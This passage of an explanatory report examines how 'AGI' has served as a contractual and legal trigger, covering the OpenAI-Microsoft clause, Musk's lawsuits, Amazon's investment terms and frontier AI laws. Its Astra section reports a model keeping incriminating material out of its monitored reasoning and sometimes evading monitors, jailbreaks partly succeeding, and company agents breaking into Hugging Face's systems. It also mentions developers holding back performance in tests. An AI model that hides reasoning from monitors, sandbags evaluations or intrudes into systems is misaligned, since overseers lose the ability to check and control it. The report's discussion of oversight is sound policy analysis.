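While the clause lasted, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. If OpenAI's revenue were $40 billion a year, an invented figure, Microsoft would receive $8 billion a year from a 20 per cent share. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI would have saved $16 billion if the panel had verified AGI in 2027 instead of 2029. It could also have offered its models through other cloud companies two years sooner.

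Other interests gave the companies reasons to cooperate. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company after October 2025, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, so it shared in OpenAI's gains. OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and had good reason to avoid a dispute with its main supplier.

The clause also made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Data Center Dynamics, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had discussed removing the clause because Microsoft and other large companies might hesitate to pay for technology they could lose. Altman told a conference that nobody at OpenAI had known at the start how much capital the company would need. "If we knew those things, we would have picked a different structure," he said.

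Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competing AI company, argued that OpenAI's board would declare AGI too late rather than too early. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), filed in February 2024, alleges that Microsoft used its influence to help Altman return as chief executive after the board fired him in November 2023. Musk argued that the new directors would have "every reason to delay" a finding of AGI, which would always be a day away, like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*. The complaint makes an allegation about the directors' loyalties but cites no case in which they put off a finding. Still, it suggests that a board's formal interest may not predict how it will vote.

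### What the expert panel lacked

An outside panel was better than a board deciding alone, but the companies announced almost nothing about it. In *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified*, TechRadar asks who would sit on the panel, who would choose the members and how they would decide. Field (2025) reports in *OpenAI has an AGI problem* that OpenAI declined to explain how it would pick the members.

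The announcement of the deal doesn't say that AGI must think across domains and learn independently, although TechRadar wrote that the deal had made AGI "a formal, technical milestone" with those requirements. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, didn't share a definition or a timeline when they appeared together on a podcast.

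The outcome could have depended on how any of these gaps was filled. A panel using the Charter's definition would have examined paid work, while one using the profit standard would have needed accountants. Microsoft could have disputed the panel's independence if OpenAI had chosen every member, and the panel could have split evenly if each company had chosen half. The announcement also sets no deadline, describes no right to test an unreleased model, and doesn't mention appeals.

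The announced terms tied different provisions to different moments. Microsoft's exclusivity lasted until AGI, and its revenue share lasted until the panel verified AGI. A limit on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology applied until someone declared AGI. If OpenAI had declared AGI in January and the panel had agreed in October, Microsoft would have kept its revenue share for those nine months. But its exclusivity could have ended in January, in October or on an earlier day when the system first met the definition. The announcement doesn't settle which date would have applied, though the full contract may have.

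Only OpenAI could start the process. The panel could reject a premature declaration, but the announcement gave neither the panel nor Microsoft a way to act if OpenAI built AGI and didn't declare it.

Around the same time, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, they would "define what that means" when the time came, instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. A laboratory can reasonably refine a research goal over time, but a panel with billions of dollars depending on its verdict would have needed the definition first.

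Brockman made his "AGI era" remark on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the April terms. If he had made it that January, Microsoft would have needed to know whether OpenAI's president had just started the process. By September, the answer no longer affected Microsoft's payments. This timing does not show that Brockman waited for the clause to end, since Astra only came out in September and Altman had made his remark to Forbes while the clause was still in force.

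### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI made this promise to prevent a race in which nobody took time for safety. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds in the next two years.

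That is more specific than "close to AGI", but OpenAI would have to estimate the chance itself, and would have to abandon its own products if it judged the chance high enough. It would also need to see a competitor's unpublished work, which the competitor might not want to show.

VERSES AI tried to invoke the promise on 19 December 2023 with an open letter in the New York Times, Wright (2023) reported that day in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*. *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI* begins with Altman's remark at Cambridge University seven weeks earlier that language models would not be enough for AGI and "We need another breakthrough." VERSES believed it had one in active inference, an approach that its chief scientist, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, had developed from a theory of how living things perceive and act. The company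 wrote that its agents matched and often surpassed the best deep-learning systems with far less data.

The letter includes no test results and no estimate of when VERSES would reach AGI. The company concedes that it is "still in the early stages", which makes it hard to argue that it had a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years. It did invite OpenAI to evaluate its work rather than take its claims purely on trust. But because the promise doesn't specify what a company must show to invoke it, any company that believes it qualifies can do so by buying a page in a newspaper.

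*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out new principles for OpenAI on 26 April 2026, the day before the Microsoft amendment. According to Index.vn, they leave out the promise to step aside. Leaving out a promise isn't the same as withdrawing it, and OpenAI had said it would be open about when and why its principles changed. Anyone who wants to rely on the promise now has to ask OpenAI whether it still stands. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, the promise would arguably lapse anyway, since it applies only when another project is about to build it first.

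### Musk's request that a court declare AGI

In his 2024 lawsuit, Musk asked a California state court for a "judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and is therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, an unreleased model that OpenAI was developing. To grant either request, a judge would have had to declare that AGI existed, which no panel or board had done.

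Musk described AGI as a machine with "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". His evidence was mostly GPT-4's exam results. The model had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, and 77 per cent on an advanced sommelier exam. He also quoted the Microsoft paper on GPT-4, which had described the model as only an incomplete AGI.

This evidence was weak even by Musk's own definition of AGI, and weaker by the contract's. Passing a written wine exam doesn't show that a system can do a sommelier's job, and no exam score shows that a system is highly autonomous. Musk's argument about procedure was better. If OpenAI's board was the only judge of whether AGI had arrived, and had reasons to delay saying so, a court was the obvious place to take the question.

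The case that reached trial in Oakland in spring 2026 was a separate federal suit over whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by pursuing profit. In its answer to that suit, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", omitting the Charter's references to autonomy and valuable work. The definition hardly came up in court. The Information reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail.

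After three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it on 18 May and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had sought $150 billion for a charitable trust, and his claim against Microsoft also failed, Fortune (2026) reports. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

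The jury decided a question about dates, so it did not find that GPT-4 fell short of AGI. The trial was probably most useful to the dispute about AGI for making the 2019 contract public, although outsiders could read it only after its AGI clause had ended.

### The condition in Amazon's investment

In February 2026, The Information reported that Amazon might invest $50 billion in OpenAI, but that $35 billion of it could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. The report cited three people involved, and the companies were still negotiating. Reuters repeated the report on 25 February in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). Two days later, Amazon announced the deal and wrote that the $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met".

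GeekWire found in documents filed with the US financial regulator that Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but would have to buy them if either of two events occurred. The first was a move by OpenAI towards a stock-market listing. The second was a "Mandatory Funding Event", after which Amazon would have five business days to pay. The public version of the documents leaves out the definition of this event, which reporters at The Verge and elsewhere speculated was AGI.

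GeekWire took a remark by Altman as a sign that Amazon's deal with OpenAI didn't include the reported AGI condition. "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," he told CNBC. But the reported condition would have required Amazon to pay when OpenAI reached AGI. Altman's remark therefore rules out another clause like Microsoft's, which would stop a deal at that point, but not the Amazon condition.

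At the end of July, Amazon reported that it had completed the investment. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon didn't explain why it had paid, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Amazon may have used its right to buy early. The AGI condition is known only from an unconfirmed report about a draft, and the payment is not evidence that anyone at Amazon thought OpenAI had AGI. Brockman made his remark a month later, so it could not have triggered the payment, whatever the undisclosed event was.

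### What a workable trigger needs

Tarn Software, the invented company, could write a better clause than any of these. Its contract with a cloud supplier might end the supplier's exclusive licence when a named version of Tarn's assistant completes at least half of 200 private freelance projects at a cost no higher than the freelancers charged. Each company would choose one assessor, those two would choose a third, and all three would receive a fixed fee. The assessors would have access to the assistant, its logs and its running costs for 60 days, and would have to rule within 90. If they missed the deadline, the licence would continue, and either company could ask for another test a year later.

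A clause that depends on AGI first needs a condition that someone can measure. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* calls OpenAI's clause "neither concrete nor easily observable" and repeats Morris and colleagues' objection about systems not yet in use. Tarn's clause avoids this problem because the assessors set the work themselves, so no customer has to adopt the assistant first.

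Whoever judges whether AGI has arrived must also have no stake in the answer. OpenAI's directors had a stake when they alone made that decision, and OpenAI would have one when judging whether to help a competitor. A fixed fee solves only part of the problem, because an assessor who hopes for more work from one of the companies also has a stake.

Even an impartial judge needs access to the evidence. Musk complained that GPT-4's design was secret, and he could say little about Q*. Tarn's assessors would see failed attempts and costs as well as the successes the company might choose to publish.

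Finally, a clause needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes. Amazon's obligation had both, since it would have expired at the end of 2028 if neither event had occurred. Its listing trigger was also straightforward. Amazon would have had to pay within four weeks of OpenAI's notice or five business days after the public filing, whichever came later.

A condition can be measurable without being a good test of AGI. Tarn could train its assistant specifically for freelance projects, and completing half of them would not make it AGI under most definitions. This matters less in a contract than in a scientific dispute, because the two companies need a result they will both accept. They would do well to leave the word "AGI" out of the contract.

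OpenAI and Microsoft chose even simpler terms in April 2026, replacing AGI with two dates and a cap on payments. Dates work well for dividing money because no expert panel has to decide whether they have passed, but they would be no use for a promise like the one in the Charter, which was meant to slow a race whenever a powerful system was close.

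## What a declaration changes in law and safety rules

OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their contract. Most lawmakers never included it in their rules, so Greg Brockman's remark on 3 September 2026 created no new duties under the main AI laws of the European Union, California or New York. Those laws apply to developers based on how much computing they use and how much money they make. Governments and companies also set conditions that depend on whether a model has dangerous abilities, and one of those conditions had changed Astra's release before Brockman spoke.

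### Computing power and revenue

| Rule | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, and for the heaviest duties revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days |
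| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations and revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Advanced hacking ability, as judged by the head of the National Security Agency | The developer may give the government early access |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Specific dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or biology | Stronger safeguards before release, and at the top level during development too |

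The EU AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models", a much lower standard than AGI despite the similar name. Under Article 3, such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks, which describes any large chatbot. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities or number of users.

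Fried reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. Assuming a round figure of 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each chip, training on 100,000 chips would pass the EU's threshold in about 28 hours and California's in less than 12 days. OpenAI almost certainly had the duties tied to these thresholds long before anyone at the company mentioned an AGI era.

Computing power is easy to count but is an imperfect guide to ability, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer operations. A very capable model could therefore fall below California's threshold. Its developer would still have the company-wide duties if any of its other models exceeded the threshold.

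The state rules may change. A bipartisan draft that circulated in Congress around the start of June 2026 would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Astra's "Critical" rating

On 1 September 2026, two days before the launch, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

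Besides running benchmarks, OpenAI had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that, when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

No OpenAI model had received this rating before. The rating led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated it more strictly and required an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. In November OpenAI released a separate model for security work, *GPT‑6 Cyber*,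 and again offered access through its Daybreak programme for trusted defenders.

Fried reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it had concluded that the model might reach the Critical level. OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks for a different reason. During a security test, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved in that incident.

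The safeguards were better than before, though far from complete. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI added separate filters and monitoring. The monitoring checks the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Astra was better than Sol at keeping incriminating material out of that reasoning. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also accepted that its restrictions would hinder legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that they would stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to repair their own weaknesses.

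Unlike Brockman's remark, the rating came with a named system, a standard, some evidence and a consequence. Outsiders can argue that Astra's attacks don't cover "many" critical systems, or that the browser wasn't hard enough to break, but they can do little more. The Michael Dukakis Institute objects that OpenAI created the scale, set the threshold for "Critical" and did the assessment itself. Under the framework, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide, overseen by a board committee.

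The institute grants that OpenAI disclosed facts against its own interest, and a rating that delays a company's flagship product is more believable than one that speeds it up. The risk is that another company, or OpenAI in a worse year, will see the same evidence and choose a lower rating. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks company frameworks should become widely mandated and be enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

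### What governments did about Astra

Before Astra's release, the US government reviewed it under a voluntary arrangement based on the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs officials to develop a classified test of hacking ability and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

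The condition is again hacking ability, so a model that was good only at finding software flaws could be covered without being AGI. A system that could do any office job could be AGI by most definitions and still not be a covered model if it was poor at finding those flaws.

The leading companies agreed to a detailed framework at the White House on 4 August, but the administration decided not to publish it. According to people familiar with the framework, cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, though one source told Nolan that neither term has a clear definition. It apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, even though Chinese open-weight models are a major concern in Washington.

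Sam Altman confirmed the review of Astra to Axios (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He called the voluntary review a "productive process" and said, "But we of course did it." According to Constantin, Brockman told reporters that the government asked for no changes. That may mean Astra's safeguards were good, but it could equally mean that the reviewers had too little time or no clear standard. The public can't tell which without the framework or the results.

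It is also unclear how voluntary the process is. A legal analysis on Mondaq predicts that it will be closer to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national-security scrutiny. The Commerce Department had set a precedent ten days after the order, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system. The order didn't give the government a way to stop Astra, but other laws might have.

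Members of Congress have proposed a more open arrangement in the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, told Nolan's readers that such decisions should be made where people can see and question them. Compulsory testing alone would not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for mandatory government evaluation before release and found that the evaluators couldn't block a release. If they missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on the agency having enough staff.

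Europe has stronger formal powers, but they start later. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission can demand access to the model, and Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Constantin notes that the evaluation powers begin only once a model is on the market. The Commission could therefore have investigated Astra after the launch, but it could not have delayed the launch to investigate. Calling Astra AGI would not have changed these powers.

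### Official documents that mention AGI

AGI appears in official documents mostly as something to study or prepare for. Section 1535 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes analysing technologies that could lead to AGI. The committee had to be set up by April 2026, whether or not anyone had built AGI.

Other documents urge governments to act before AGI arrives. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a 2024 report in which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. In 2025 a panel convened by former presidents of the UN General Assembly recommended that the Assembly hold a special session on AGI. Neither recommendation is binding, and there would be much less reason to follow either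 if AGI were already here.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to a legal trigger. It would require officials to prepare options, possibly including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. But computing power, not superintelligence, would determine which developers must submit to testing.

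Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments can start talking without defining the term, and may even find that easier. But if either later promised to act when superintelligence arrived, they would have the same trouble with definitions as OpenAI and Microsoft.

### Whether AGI would make a good legal trigger

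There is a case for mentioning AGI in law. Many people worry less about any one dangerous skill than about a system that can do nearly everything they can, because it might take their jobs or escape human control. A cybersecurity rating doesn't show whether a system has such broad abilities. A list of dangerous abilities also misses any that nobody thought to include. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki expects future models to have new "transformative capabilities", but he doesn't know what they will be and says that developers may not be testing for them today.

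A condition based on general ability could cover such a system, but it is hard to write one that works. Suppose a law required a permit to release AGI and used the ten-ability scorecard, on which AGI means a score of 100 per cent. Tarn Software could switch off its assistant's long-term memory, so that the assistant scored at most 90 per cent, and release it without a permit. Customers could then add the memory back with a separate program. A lower threshold would make this harder, but lawmakers would have to justify the number, and the developer would still control most of the evidence. A company could also avoid the term "AGI", as Anthropic's leaders do.

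Such a law could also take effect too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems before Astra's release, when hardly anyone accepted that AGI existed. A system can become dangerous in one field long before it is competent in all the others, and a rule that applied only to generally competent systems would have left the public unprotected until then.

Developers can also get around rules based on computing power by training more efficiently, and rules based on dangerous abilities by holding back a model's best performance in a test. But an inspector can at least count operations or try to reproduce an attack. For now, AGI is more useful as a subject for planning, like the Pentagon committee's, than as a condition for a permit or a fine. That could change if independent groups agreed on a test of general ability and who would run it.

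### The November proposal to limit superintelligence

Less than three months after Brockman's "AGI era" remark, he and Altman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman added on X that the limits could also rise as human abilities grow, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

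The yardstick came from Pachocki, who had suggested perplexity eight days earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers split a text into N tokens, record the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its loss and perplexity are lower. Pachocki expects the new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading the models'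 written reasoning.

Perplexity has advantages over both AGI and computing power as the basis for a limit. It is a number that developers already track. It also reflects efficiency, so a company that trained a better model with fewer operations would still move closer to the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers it to computing power for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

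Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's own loss curve and an offer to work together. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. One is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the second stage of its training. Two models can have the same loss and very different abilities:

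| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but o1 and o3 scored higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140, but their losses were almost identical, so a limit on loss would not have distinguished them.

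Kaplan also warns that a developer can shift the figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. And if companies faced a limit on loss alone, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make progress. Kaplan would measure overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements" alongside perplexity, so the two men disagree less than the exchange might suggest.

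Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a sentence, and the negative logarithm of that probability, their total loss, is 12. If one model splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, though neither predicts the sentence better. Dividing the total by the number of letters instead would fix this, provided that every company used the same text.

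None of these corrections gives perplexity a human baseline. OpenAI's principle concerns how capable AI becomes "relative to people", and a loss of 0.69 doesn't correspond to the ability of a clerk, a scientist or a government. Someone would still have to compare what models with that loss can do with what people can do, which would require the disputed tests of general ability. The proposal is useful because developers could agree to stop at a number without first agreeing on whether a model is AGI.

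It was also only a proposal. In *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since Pachocki wants an industry standard that would set a first limit and state what developers must achieve before passing it. But he hasn't proposed a number for that limit, and companies that set their own limits can raise them.

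### Investors, public alarm and legal liability

A declaration can still affect people who have no legal duty to respond to it, though the evidence from September is thin. Share prices moved after Jensen Huang's post, but investors were also reacting to Astra's release, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the word "AGI". Public worry had other causes too. Fried reports that concern about the pace of AI had grown louder since the July disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, and Landymore mentions a series of hacks and major technical outages that autumn. Such incidents probably alarm people more than an executive's opinion about what counts as AGI.

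In the United States, a company that declares AGI without good evidence could face action from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims to consumers and expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. In 2024 the commission brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". It alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. A company that sold an assistant as "AGI, able to do any office job" without testing it would run much the same risk.

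Brockman's remark is much harder to challenge. It was a personal opinion that cited no standard, so a regulator would struggle to find a false factual claim in it. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, but it was reportedly asking about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

US securities law prohibits false or misleading statements that matter to people buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies such as OpenAI. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI. Opinions get more protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis.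 If an executive told investors "I believe we have AGI" while hiding internal tests that showed the opposite, a court might well find the statement misleading.

By that reasoning, the riskiest part of Huang's September post was the number of chips, which he later corrected. A figure like that is easier to prove wrong than "AGI has arrived", which can mean almost anything.

California's SB 53 adds a narrower prohibition. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Declaring that a model is AGI wouldn't normally count as a statement about catastrophic risk, but it would if the developer added that the model cannot help anyone attack a power station.

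These rules can discourage specific claims, because a company that names a model, a definition and a score gives regulators and shareholders something they can prove false. A cautious lawyer might prefer the company's president to say only "we're there". Published test results would reduce the risk, because a company that can show a reasonable basis for its claim has a good defence.
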